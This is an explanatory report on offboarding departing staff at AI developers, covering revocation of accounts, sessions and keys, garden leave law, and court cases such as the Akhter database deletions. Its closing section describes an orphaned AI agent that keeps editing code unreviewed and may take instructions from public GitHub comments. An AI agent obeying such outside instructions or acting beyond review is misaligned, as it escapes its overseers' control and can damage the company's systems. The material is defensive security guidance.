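# Offboarding procedures for departing staff at AI developers

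## What has to happen when someone leaves an AI developer

Offboarding is the process by which an employer ends a departing worker's access to its systems, recovers its property and restates the duties that continue after the last day. Personnel departments call these workers leavers, a term that includes contractors and visiting researchers as well as employees. Nearly every organisation has some version of the procedure, and an AI developer (a company that trains AI models) follows much the same steps as a bank or a hospital. An AI developer differs in what its leavers had access to while they worked there, and in how small some of the valuable items are.

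### What a leaver may still hold

| What the leaver holds | What the employer can do | Where that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Working access: accounts, open sessions, keys, a building pass | Revocation (cancelling a credential so that it no longer works) and rotation (replacing a shared secret so that the old one becomes useless) | Credentials that nobody recorded |
| Equipment: laptop, phone, storage drives | Recovery, checked against an inventory | Files that someone copied off the device earlier |
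| Copies of files: on personal devices, in private cloud accounts, on paper | A request for return or deletion, a signed statement, a search of the logs | Copies the employer cannot see |
| Knowledge | A reminder of confidentiality duties, and a lawsuit if the leaver breaks them | No control removes it |

An employer can cancel a leaver's password without their help. It needs some cooperation to get a laptop back from their home office, and it depends largely on their honesty to recover files from a private cloud account. It cannot take back what the leaver knows, and reminding them to keep it confidential may not be enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

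Working access is the part the employer controls best, but it takes several forms. Many companies use single sign-on, which lets staff log in to many systems through one identity provider, the central system that holds their accounts and confirms their identity to other systems. Disabling the account there cuts off many kinds of access at once, but may leave others in place. A session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in for a set time, can keep working after the account is disabled. A static key, such as a key to a cloud service, works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. A service account belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, so a leaver who knows its password can keep using it. Access that survives the departure in any of these ways is called residual access.

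### What is at stake

The most obvious thing a departing employee could steal is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because they are the product of heavy spending on data, algorithms and computing and because a thief could abuse the model almost without restraint. The weights are stored as files, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

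Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, compare a stolen weight file with a stolen training recipe. Whoever has the weights can run and adapt that one model immediately, without further research. A recipe yields nothing at first, but it can improve every model its new owner later trains. To benefit from it, the thief needs computing power, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. A rival developer already has all of these, so when an employee leaves to join one, the recipe may well be the more serious loss.

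Better methods save a great deal of computing. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Some of the methods behind such gains run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a departing employee would have to copy, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism, for example, is central to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Exit controls on files and devices can catch someone copying a large codebase, but they do very little to protect an idea that a person can remember and explain.

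*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a note of advice by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick, adds training data and deployment methods to the list. Experiment results belong there too, including failures, because a rival who knows what did not work can avoid the cost of trying it. A credential that still works on a computing cluster, the large group of linked chips on which a developer trains its models, may let someone who has left read the code, data and weights stored there and use very expensive machines.

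### Who does what

The manager is usually the first to hear of a resignation and knows best what the person worked on. Human resources (HR) sets the last day and does the paperwork. IT closes accounts and collects equipment, security examines the logs and assesses the risk, and legal handles the person's continuing duties and any dispute. No department can do all of this alone. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change*, addressed to state departments, calls for HR and payroll, IT staff and security officers to coordinate.

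The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its catalogue of security controls that in organisations with many employees, some of the people who need to know about a departure hear of it late or not at all. It suggests automatic alerts. When a contractor leaves, the contractor's own employer may be the only party that knows, so NIST advises requiring outside providers to report the departure of anyone who holds the organisation's credentials, badges or system privileges.

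Careful, timely offboarding also helps protect a company's legal position, even if it fails to stop a leak. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Employer Best Practices for Handling Confidential Information* (2025) explains that when a company sues over stolen trade secrets, courts generally look at whether it took reasonable measures to protect them. In *Better Holdco v. Beeline Loans* (2023), which the firm cites, a federal court in New York held that a company had done enough. The evidence included confidentiality agreements, limits on who could see what, periodic access reviews and a practice of ending access at departure.

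### The procedure in order

NIST's controls and the law firms' advice list duties without fixing a full sequence. Together with ordinary IT practice they suggest this one:

1. The manager tells HR, and HR alerts IT, security and legal at the same time.
2. Manager, HR and security decide when access ends. They may choose garden leave, a paid notice period that keeps the leaver away from work and systems.
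3. IT lists what the leaver can reach or has borrowed, including static keys, shared secrets and outside projects.
4. Security preserves the logs and reviews recent downloads.
5. The manager reassigns the leaver's files, running jobs and service accounts, so that the company does not lock itself out.
6. HR or legal holds an exit interview, restates the continuing duties and asks what company material sits on personal devices or accounts.
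7. The leaver returns that material, deletes remaining copies as agreed, and signs a termination certificate stating as much.
8. IT disables the account at the identity provider, ends open sessions, revokes keys, rotates shared secrets and cancels the building pass.
9. IT recovers the laptop, phone, drives and security key (a small physical device that proves identity at login). If security suspects theft, it makes a forensic image, an exact copy of a device's storage that can serve as evidence, before anyone reuses the machine.
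10. The manager tells outside collaborators and suppliers that the person no longer acts for the company.
11. Security checks for residual access and files a record of the whole exit.

The order of the steps can vary. When a company dismisses someone, step 8 may come first. NIST notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the person about the dismissal.

### What the general standards require

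NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, covers offboarding more fully than the other widely used standards. US agencies use it for their own systems, and many private companies borrow from it. Under its control PS-4, on the termination of employment, the organisation must disable system access within a set time, revoke the person's credentials, hold an exit interview on security topics, retrieve security-related property (including login tokens, keys, identification cards and technical manuals), and keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled. Two optional additions cover a signed acknowledgment of legally binding duties after employment, and automated alerts about the departure or automated disabling of access.

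Control PS-5 covers people who change jobs inside the organisation. It requires the organisation to review whether they still need their existing access and to change it to fit the new post. This also makes later exits easier, because a researcher who has moved through four teams and kept the permissions of each leaves many more permissions to revoke.

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified US government information have a shorter text to follow. NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-171, covers both termination and transfer in requirement 03.09.02. When employment ends, the company must disable the person's access within a set time, revoke their credentials and retrieve property. Exit interviews appear only in the accompanying discussion of good practice, so a company could meet the requirement without holding one.

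Companies can seek certification against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Its control 6.5 requires that security responsibilities which outlast the job be "defined, enforced and communicated" to the people concerned, according to the text reproduced on a compliance adviser's page, *ISO 27001 6.5 Responsibilities After Termination or Change of Employment Requirement*. The companion guidance, which ISMS.online quotes, gives confidentiality as an example of such a responsibility. Control 6.5 does not itself cover closing accounts. Control 5.11 covers equipment, and requires staff and other parties to return all the organisation's assets when their employment or contract ends or changes (ISO, 2022).

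None of these texts contains a number of hours. Where the deadline should stand in PS-4, PS-5 and 03.09.02, NIST prints a blank for an "organization-defined time period", and control 6.5 has no deadline to fill in. Organisations have filled the blank very differently:

- TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, the rule at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, allows 72 hours after the last day, unless the supervisor or HR directs otherwise.
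- The Massachusetts Comptroller expects departments to remove access within 24 hours of a retirement, transfer, termination or similar change.
- The US Defense Department chose four hours for 03.09.02 in a memorandum of April 2025, which ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171 R2 to R3 Transition Guide* (2025) reproduces.
- Sullivan & Cromwell advise employers to end all access to buildings and servers the moment the work ends.

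The Defense Department's four-hour limit looks like the most demanding official one, but it had little force when the department issued it. DARPA (2026), the department's research agency, noted in a January training presentation that Revision 3 did not yet apply under CMMC, the department's scheme for certifying contractors' security. The memorandum that set the limit also gives companies 24 hours to notify the people who manage accounts, but a company that wants to meet the limit will have to notify them much sooner.

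Sources conflict on the time limit for cloud services that sell to the US government. *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, on the reference site myctrl.tools, gives one hour as the limit set by FedRAMP, the programme that vets such services. According to FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page based on a May 2026 version of the NIST catalogue, the programme assigns no value for PS-4 or PS-5. FedRAMP's page is the better authority on its rules. That page also lists PS-4 in all three of its security classes, automated shutdown or alerts in the strictest class only, and the signed acknowledgment in none.

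An AI developer can therefore set itself a long deadline and still comply with PS-4. A written policy is also weak evidence of what the developer does in practice, which audit reports cover.

### What AI-specific guidance adds

Guidance for AI developers contains little about departing staff. The usual starting point is RAND's 2024 report, which covers the theft of model weights by all kinds of attackers. In a newsletter summary, RAND picked out three immediate steps: give fewer people access to the weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. None is an exit procedure, though the first reduces the number of departures that put the weights at risk.

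The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the five security levels of the 2024 framework, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker, to cover methods and know-how as well as weights. It lists 44 ways of stealing such knowledge, including "risks from former employees", which the 2024 report did not have. To address these risks, it suggests non-disclosure agreements, screening during offboarding, and clear warnings about the consequences of unauthorised sharing.

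Twenty specialists in AI research and security advised on the report, around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged the former-employee risk feasible even for the weakest attacker in the framework, someone with limited expertise, a few days and at most $1,000, because it exploits human and procedural failures at the company. These ratings are expert judgments of what could happen and don't measure how often former employees leak.

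The framework lists "structured offboarding" at level 2, among measures it considers good practice at low cost. Under its one-sentence description, departing staff and contractors should lose all physical and system access in a "timely" way, hand back devices and storage media, confirm that they have returned or deleted data in personal accounts, and be reminded of their continuing obligations. For detail, the framework refers readers to NIST's general controls PS-4 and PS-5, which leave the deadline for removing access to each organization.

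Placing offboarding at level 2 is a little odd, because that level is meant to stop outside hackers who start with no access to the organisation. Insiders, including disgruntled employees, are in the framework's next class of attacker. Level 3 does include "rigorous" offboarding, but the personnel measures listed there are spot checks, screening of new hires and software that flags unusual behaviour. There is no description of what a more rigorous exit would involve.

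Some of the other measures in the 2024 framework may help more with a clean exit than the sentence on offboarding. From level 2, the framework requires weights to be kept only on servers, not on laptops. Level 3 includes administrator rights that expire automatically after a set period, a ban on personal devices and, with rare exceptions, a ban on removable drives. If a developer enforces these rules, it has fewer credentials to revoke when someone leaves, and the leaver should have no local copy of the weights to return.

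Counihan and colleagues, who address departures from AI companies most directly, tell employers to treat offboarding as a compliance exercise, with device recovery, log checks and sworn exit certifications. They also advise watching valuable employees more closely before they resign, for instance when they sell their equity or interview elsewhere. The advice is a response to allegations in recent lawsuits, many of which concern an employee's final days. They give no evidence of how well any of the steps work.

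## Choosing when to cut access

An employer can end a departing employee's access on the day it learns of the departure, on the last day of work, or in stages between the two. NIST's controls offer little guidance on this choice because the time limit for disabling access in PS-4 starts only when employment ends. An employer can therefore let someone who resigns with a month's notice keep full access for the whole month and still comply.

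### Three ways to handle the notice period

An immediate cut-off ends all access as soon as someone resigns or is dismissed. Employers call it a walk-out when someone also escorts the leaver from the building. The leaver can't copy files afterwards, but the employer loses the handover. A researcher who goes at an hour's notice can't explain which training runs were unreliable or where the current version of a dataset is, and colleagues may spend weeks working it out. If everyone who resigns is walked out, other staff learn to hide their plans until they have everything they want from their laptops, and the employer loses its early warning of departures.

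With reduced access, the leaver keeps only what the handover needs during the notice period, perhaps email, shared documents and the code they have to explain. IT removes access to model weights, unreleased training code and administrator functions. This preserves most of the handover, but it works only if the developer can grant these permissions separately. A company that gives every researcher one broad permission to its computing cluster can't make that change quickly. The leaver will also keep hearing new ideas unless the manager stops inviting them to the relevant meetings.

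Garden leave cuts off access immediately and stops the leaver from starting at a rival until the paid notice period ends. It's the only one of these choices that reduces the value of what the person remembers, because some of that knowledge goes out of date during the leave. At the past rate of improvement in language models, the computing needed for a given performance would fall by about 65% over a year of leave. That is an average for the field, and a researcher's sense of which approaches fail may stay useful for much longer. The employer pays a full salary for no work and loses much of the handover. The researcher loses months in a fast-moving field, which may put off future recruits.

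No choice made at the time of resignation can undo copying that happened earlier.

### Matching the choice to the exit

The table gives common practice, which no standard prescribes.

| Kind of exit | Usual choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation to a competitor | Immediate cut-off, or garden leave where the contract allows it | The employer may not know where the person is going |
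| Other resignation | Notice period, ideally with reduced access | The employer relies on the leaver's own account of their plans |
| Dismissal | Cut-off during the conversation, or just before it | IT has to know before the person does |
| Mass layoff | Cut-off for everyone on the list at once | Mistakes in the list, and leaks of it |
| End of a contract | Automatic expiry on the contract date | Early endings and informal extensions |
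| Internal transfer | Removal of old access after a short overlap | Nobody thinks of it as a departure |

The case for cutting access immediately is strongest when an employee is dismissed, because the employee may be angry and the employer has usually given up on a useful handover.

A mass layoff creates the same risk with many people at once. US federal law generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of one, and some companies close people's accounts on the first day but pay them for all 60, which is in effect garden leave. IT needs the names in advance, but each extra person who sees the list makes a leak more likely, and a wrong name locks out someone who is staying.

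Contractors' access should be easier to end on time, because IT can set an expiry date when it creates the account and then doesn't need to be told when the contract ends. The account can still outlast the work if the contractor leaves early and only the supplier knows, or if a project overruns and a busy manager extends the account by a year to be safe.

An automated system can miss a transfer because HR's database shows a new post and no end date, so the alert for leavers never goes out. Keeping the old access for a fixed period, such as two weeks, lets the person finish handing over, provided somebody sets the end date at the start.

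### Where the signal from HR to IT arrives late

In many companies HR enters a last day in the personnel database, which passes it to the identity provider, and the identity provider disables the account. That works well when HR has known the date for weeks. A dismissal leaves much less room for delay, as an invented example shows:

- **Tuesday, 09:00.** A manager and HR decide to dismiss a researcher at 15:00. HR gives the name and time to one person in IT and one in security.
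- **11:00.** Security preserves the logs. IT prepares to move the researcher's running jobs to a team account.
- **14:55.** HR confirms by phone that the meeting is going ahead.
- **15:00.** The meeting starts, and IT disables the account.
- **15:05.** IT checks that the account no longer works and tells HR.

Suppose HR skips the morning warning and records the dismissal at 16:30, after the 15:00 meeting. If the identity provider collects changes from the personnel database once a night, at 02:00, the researcher keeps access for eleven hours after hearing the news. If HR holds the meeting early, at 14:30, and forgets to tell IT, the researcher keeps access for half an hour. If IT cuts access too early, at 14:40 for a 15:00 meeting, the researcher learns of the dismissal from an error message.

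In a resignation, the delay often starts with the manager:

- **Monday, 10:00.** A researcher tells her manager that she will leave on Friday of the following week.
- **10:30 to 17:00.** The manager tries to persuade her to stay and tells nobody else.
- **17:30.** The manager emails HR, where everyone has gone home.
- **Tuesday, 09:30.** HR enters the last day and alerts IT and security.
- **11:00.** The manager and security agree that she needs email and shared documents, but no longer needs the weights or the training code.
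- **14:00.** IT makes the change.
- **Friday of the following week, 17:00.** She goes home for the last time. Her account works until midnight, because the personnel database stores a date without an hour.

She kept full access for 28 hours after resigning, and her remaining access lasted until seven hours after she left. A deadline counted from the last day would address only the second delay. To shorten the first, the employer can require managers to tell HR about a resignation before they try to persuade the employee to stay. IT can then suspend the most sensitive permissions immediately, since it can easily restore them if the employee changes their mind.

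### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a press release of May 2026, the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and dismissed both brothers in a remote meeting on February 18, 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what prosecutors allege happened next:

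| Time (approximate) | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and his remote connection to the network |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get in and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
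| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

The company cut off Sohaib's access on time but missed his brother's. The indictment gives no reason. The discovery that led to the dismissals was about Sohaib, so the instruction to IT may have named only him, but that is a guess.

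A deadline measured in hours gives little protection against an angry insider. Ninety-six databases were deleted in 56 minutes, about one every 35 seconds. Under the Defense Department's four-hour limit, the company could have closed Muneeb's account as late as 8:50 p.m., three hours after the last deletion. Even a prompt cut-off would not have stopped everything, because the files he allegedly copied that evening were already on the laptop he still had at home. An AI developer might lose training data or saved copies of a model in progress to similar deletions. Backups that no single employee can delete would limit the damage even when the cut-off fails.

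Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The plea and verdict leave parts of the timeline unsettled, and the department's own accounts differ. According to its press release, both brothers deleted the databases over "several hours", whereas the indictment attributes the deletions to Muneeb and places them within less than an hour. Sohaib's sentencing was originally due on September 9. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026 without naming the defendant.

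### When the decision depends on the leaver's word

Some employers immediately cut access for people joining a competitor but let everyone else keep it while they work out their notice. Apple appears to have followed this approach with Di Liu, a senior product design engineer who worked on its Vision Pro headset. Apple sued him for breach of contract in a California state court in June 2025 (Apple, 2025). The account below consists of Apple's allegations.

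On October 18, 2024, Liu received a job offer from Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses. He resigned on October 30, citing family and health, and did not mention Snap. Apple let him stay for its standard two weeks and keep his access. On November 12, three days before he left, he copied more than a dozen folders containing thousands of files to his personal cloud storage. He had repeatedly opened the internal page that reminds departing staff to return company material. Apple says it would have ended his access immediately if he had told the truth.

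If this is right, the policy failed in the situation it was meant for. Someone who plans to take files has the most reason to lie about their next job, and lying gave Liu two more weeks of access. A colleague with no such plan who named Snap would have lost access that day, along with any chance to hand over their work. Staff can see that lying would keep their access longer, and in a separate lawsuit over a different engineer, Chang Liu, who moved to OpenAI, Apple alleges that recruits were coached to avoid a walk-out.

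Asking departing staff about their next employer still has some value. Many will answer truthfully, and a false answer can help the company in court, as Apple hopes here, although by then the files have already left the company.

The truth probably wouldn't have protected them, either. A cut-off on October 30 would have prevented the copying on November 12, but Liu had the offer for twelve days before he resigned, with full access throughout. An employee who expects to be escorted out on resigning can copy first and resign afterwards. This is the best argument for Counihan and colleagues' advice to watch valuable employees more closely before they give notice.

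A developer can avoid much of the problem by basing the decision on what the leaver can access. Everyone with access to weights or unreleased training code would lose it on giving notice, whether they were joining a rival or retiring, but would keep any other access they needed for the handover. They would then gain nothing by lying about where they were going. The employer would lose some useful work from people who posed no risk, and security staff would still need to check the logs from the weeks before the resignation.

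### Garden leave in California and the UK

Garden leave and a non-compete clause both delay a move to a rival. During garden leave, the person is still an employee, with pay and a duty of loyalty. A non-compete starts after the job ends and usually comes without pay.

California employers have little power to delay a departing employee's move to a rival. State law voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession, and most employees can quit without notice. An employer can pay a departing employee to stay home for two weeks, but the employee can still resign immediately and join a rival the next day. A contract that bound the employee for months would risk being void under the same law. Developers in San Francisco therefore have to rely mainly on cutting access and on confidentiality duties.

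In the UK, an employer can set a contractual notice period of several months and keep the employee at home for all of it, which is known as garden leave. It can also add a non-compete, but courts enforce one only if it is reasonable. Fortune (2025) reported that London-based Google DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to 12 months against some AI researchers. Futurism described garden leave of similar length there, and noted that outsiders don't know exactly which companies DeepMind counts as competitors. These are press reports about private contracts, and they differ on whether the main restriction is garden leave or a non-compete.

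UK ministers proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in May 2023 but had not enacted it by the general election of July 2024, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. In November 2025, a new government published a working paper whose options included a three-month cap, different caps for large and small companies, and a complete ban (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The competition regulator, the CMA, favoured a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Under that proposal, highly paid AI researchers would still face non-competes, though probably shorter ones.

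AI companies then joined the campaign for change. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders that called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, in Ukrainian). On October 9, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to stop non-competes from acting as a "drag on innovation", the barrister Crane wrote that day in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026).

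The effect on garden leave depends on details the government has not settled. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that companies will use more of it. But she also reports that Burnham intends to restrict long notice periods, which would limit garden leave because it cannot last longer than the notice period. The Budget later in October did little to clarify the promise, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

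Google did announce a change to DeepMind's contracts in November 2026, but it concerned a different restriction, a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that, after staff protested, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires.

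## Revoking accounts, sessions and keys

Once an employer decides when a departing employee's access will end, IT has to revoke it on every system. A researcher at an AI developer may have a company account, a dozen open browser sessions, a personal login at a code-hosting site, keys in files on a laptop, and jobs running on the cluster under their name. IT has to close each of these in a different place, and any it misses can remain active for months after the company account is closed.

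### The order of work

A sensible order for the day is:

1. Disable the account at the identity provider, so that the leaver can't log in again.
2. End the sessions that are already open.
3. Remove the leaver's accounts outside single sign-on.
4. Cancel their personal access tokens (strings that let a script act as its owner), SSH keys (files that log a person in to a remote machine without a password) and cloud keys.
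5. Rotate the shared secrets that the leaver could read.
6. Give service accounts and scheduled jobs a new owner.

IT should disable a leaver's account before ending its sessions, because otherwise the leaver can log straight back in. A similar problem can occur in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where users take on a role, a set of permissions, for a limited time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, revoking a role's sessions blocks only people who took on the role before the revocation. A leaver whose account still works can take on the role again and regain its permissions.

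A nightly job that runs under the leaver's own account may stop when IT disables the account. In a planned exit, the manager can move such jobs to a team account during the notice period. After a sudden dismissal, the team may have to find out which jobs stopped and restart them.

### Why sessions outlast the account

For many kinds of application, Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, issues two tokens at login. The access token opens a service, such as email, for one hour by default, and the service can check it without contacting Entra. When the access token expires, the application can use the refresh token to request a new one, and Microsoft explains that Entra then rechecks whether the user is still allowed in. If IT disables an account at 17:00, Entra will reject the next request for a token, but an access token issued at 16:55 can work until 17:55.

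Most browser-based applications also issue their own session token. Entra can't cancel that token, and the application may not send the user back to Entra until it expires. A former employee could therefore keep access for two weeks to a web tool that keeps people logged in that long.

When an employee loses their job, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke the refresh tokens and disable the person's registered devices. A company can also have Entra send account changes to other applications automatically, typically every 20 to 40 minutes, but each application will end the person's sessions only if someone has set it up to do so.

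Cloud sessions can last longer. On AWS, a role session lasts one hour by default, but administrators can extend it to 12, and some other temporary credentials last up to 36, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS checks permissions each time someone uses such a credential, so an administrator can block it by attaching a rule that denies the leaver all access. AWS's instructions for removing a user tell administrators to keep the rule for at least 12 hours, because a session that is still running regains its permissions if they remove the rule sooner.

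*Continuous access evaluation* reports that Microsoft tried much shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

### Pushing revocation to other systems

In Microsoft's alternative, continuous access evaluation, Entra notifies a service when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions. The service then refuses the access token, even though its signature is valid and it has not expired. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the system's general release to January 2022. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

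It has gaps that matter for offboarding:

- Microsoft built it first for its own email, chat and file services. Other applications have to add support.
- It doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors and visiting researchers.
- A change to someone's group membership can take up to a day to have an effect. An employer that reduces a leaver's access during the notice period by taking them out of a group should also revoke their sessions, which makes the change apply immediately.
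- Access tokens under this system last up to 28 hours instead of one, so a service that misses the notification could let a leaver in for longer than before.

The same idea now has an industry standard. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, approved final versions of three specifications for sharing information about security events between systems. One of them, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines a "session revoked" message that can identify a single session or every session of a given user on a given device. The specification sets the message's format, but the message helps only if the receiving service acts on it.

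Many services that researchers use apparently don't let an identity provider end a user's sessions. Okta, a large identity provider, has a Universal Logout function that signs a user out of other companies' applications. As of July 2026, Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* listed full support for applications including Slack, Zoom, Google Workspace and Google Cloud. Microsoft's applications had only partial support, meaning that Okta can revoke their refresh tokens but existing access tokens work until they expire. GitHub, AWS, the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases were not on the list. Administrators may still be able to end sessions in those services, but they have to remember to do it for each one.

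### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a leaver can still get in somewhere. For each credential *i*, let *rᵢ* be the time from departure until someone explicitly revokes it, and *lᵢ* the lifetime it has left at departure. The credential stops working at whichever comes first, and the window lasts until the final credential stops:

*W* = maxᵢ min(*rᵢ*, *lᵢ*)

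Suppose a researcher leaves at 17:00 with four newly issued credentials. At 17:10 IT disables her account and revokes her refresh token, but does nothing else.

| Credential | Remaining lifetime | Time to explicit revocation | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 1 hour | Never | 1 hour |
| Web session | 12 hours | Never | 12 hours |
| Refresh token | 30 days | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
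| Static key | No expiry | Never | No limit |

The window has no end because the static key doesn't expire. If a quarterly review finds the key after 45 days, the window is 45 days. If IT cancels the key two hours after she leaves, the window falls to 12 hours, the length of the web session. If IT also ends the web session after 30 minutes, the window is two hours, because the key is then the last credential to stop working. A system that sent the revocation to the email service within 15 minutes would not shorten the window. IT should work on the credential that stays valid longest, which is often not the one its tools handle best.

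The calculation needs a small correction because some credentials can produce others. The researcher could still use her refresh token to get a new access token until 17:10, so she might hold one that works until almost 18:10. If IT had taken no action on the account, she could have kept getting access tokens for 30 days, or indefinitely if the provider issues a new refresh token at each use.

The formula measures how long access lasts, but not what someone could do with it. In the Akhter case, the deletions took less than an hour, according to the indictment. The formula is more useful if a developer calculates a separate window for each valuable asset, so that a forgotten login to the room-booking system doesn't obscure continued access to the model weights. Because IT can include only the credentials it knows about, the true window may be longer than the calculated one.

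### Accounts and keys outside single sign-on

Oliver Newbury, a former security chief at Barclays, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that many organisations issue security keys, API tokens and service credentials outside their central identity systems and don't automatically revoke them when staff leave. Anyone who uses one later looks like an authorised user, so monitoring software may not raise an alarm.

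GitHub, where many companies keep their code, is a common example. A researcher often joins the company's GitHub organisation with a personal account that they had before the job and will keep afterwards. The company has to remove that account from the organisation and from any individual repositories (projects' stores of code) it can access. It also has to deal with any tokens the researcher created for scripts. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites for keys published by accident and found 119 working GitHub tokens. Together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and a single token reached 3,496. Twenty of the tokens could change the instructions a company uses to build and release its software automatically. Owners who publish their keys by accident may not be typical, but a script's token can clearly give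 access to far more than the script's own project.

A leaver's computer may hold many such strings. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines that a piece of malware had infected. More than half of the infected machines were automated build servers rather than people's workstations. GitGuardian also sells tools for finding exposed secrets, so it gains from alarming numbers.

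Shared secrets are harder still, because IT has to know which ones the leaver could read. GitGuardian found at least one secret in about 32% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 6% of public ones, and 28% of the incidents it recorded involved secrets that appeared only in chat and other collaboration tools. A researcher who could open most of the company's code could therefore read passwords that nobody deliberately gave them. IT can't replace all of these quickly, so it makes sense to start with secrets that open something valuable and can be used from outside the company's network. The task is much easier if the developer keeps its secrets in a central store that logs who fetched each one, because IT can then look up which ones the leaver fetched.

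Google Cloud treats some steps for removing a departing user as optional, depending partly on how much the company trusts the person. Trust is a poor reason to leave a key in place, because an honest person may forget about a key in an old folder, and a thief who later breaks into their laptop can use it. If the departure was hostile, the software company Acquia also recommends reviewing the person's recent code changes in case they added a backdoor.

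### Clusters, weights and research accounts

On a training cluster, the leaver's SSH key may be in a list of permitted keys on the login machines. If nobody has connected that list to the identity provider, disabling the company account leaves the key working. Removing the key doesn't necessarily close open connections or stop running programs, so IT has to end those too. Some organisations avoid the list by issuing login certificates that expire after a few hours and that staff can renew only through single sign-on.

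Developers often keep model weights in storage buckets, which are large folders in a cloud service. A researcher may reach a bucket through a team role, a rule that names them personally, a static key, or a signed link that works for anyone who has it until it expires. IT should check the permissions on the bucket itself for both the leaver's company and private email addresses, since a colleague may have added the private one to get around a login problem. IT should also check buckets that hold checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, because a late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

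Model-hosting and experiment-tracking accounts are easy to forget. A researcher may have joined the company's workspace on Hugging Face or Weights & Biases with a personal account, like the GitHub account described above. An experiment tracker holds the settings and results of past runs, including failed ones. Before IT removes a departing researcher from the company's workspace, the team should check that no important run is recorded only in their private one.

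Researchers also leave keys in datasets. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 221,303 live credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, including 349 GitHub tokens. Many probably come from web pages and code collected in bulk, so the total is weak evidence of how carefully AI researchers treat their own keys. The finding still suggests that IT should search the datasets a leaver published as well as their code.

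### Agents and service accounts left behind

Software that a leaver set up can keep running after the last day, and more of it now consists of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a code repository or a cloud account. It needs permission to use them, and the researcher who starts it often lends it their own. What happens at departure depends on the kind of permission:

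| The agent uses | After IT disables the leaver's company account | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The leaver's own login | It loses access when its current tokens expire | Restart it under a team account, if the team needs it |
| A token or static key that the leaver created | It may keep working, and logs may show the leaver's name | Cancel the credential and issue a narrower one |
| A service account | It keeps working | Name a new owner and rotate any key the leaver could read |

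Suppose a researcher sets up an agent that reads nightly test results, proposes code changes and answers comments on a public GitHub page. It uses a token she created. After she leaves, it keeps changing the company's code, and nobody reviews its work because everyone thinks of it as hers. If it takes instructions from the public comments, she can still direct it without any access of her own. Cancelling her accounts would not fix this. The new owner has to check who can give the agent orders, what standing instructions it has, and whether it has created credentials for other agents.

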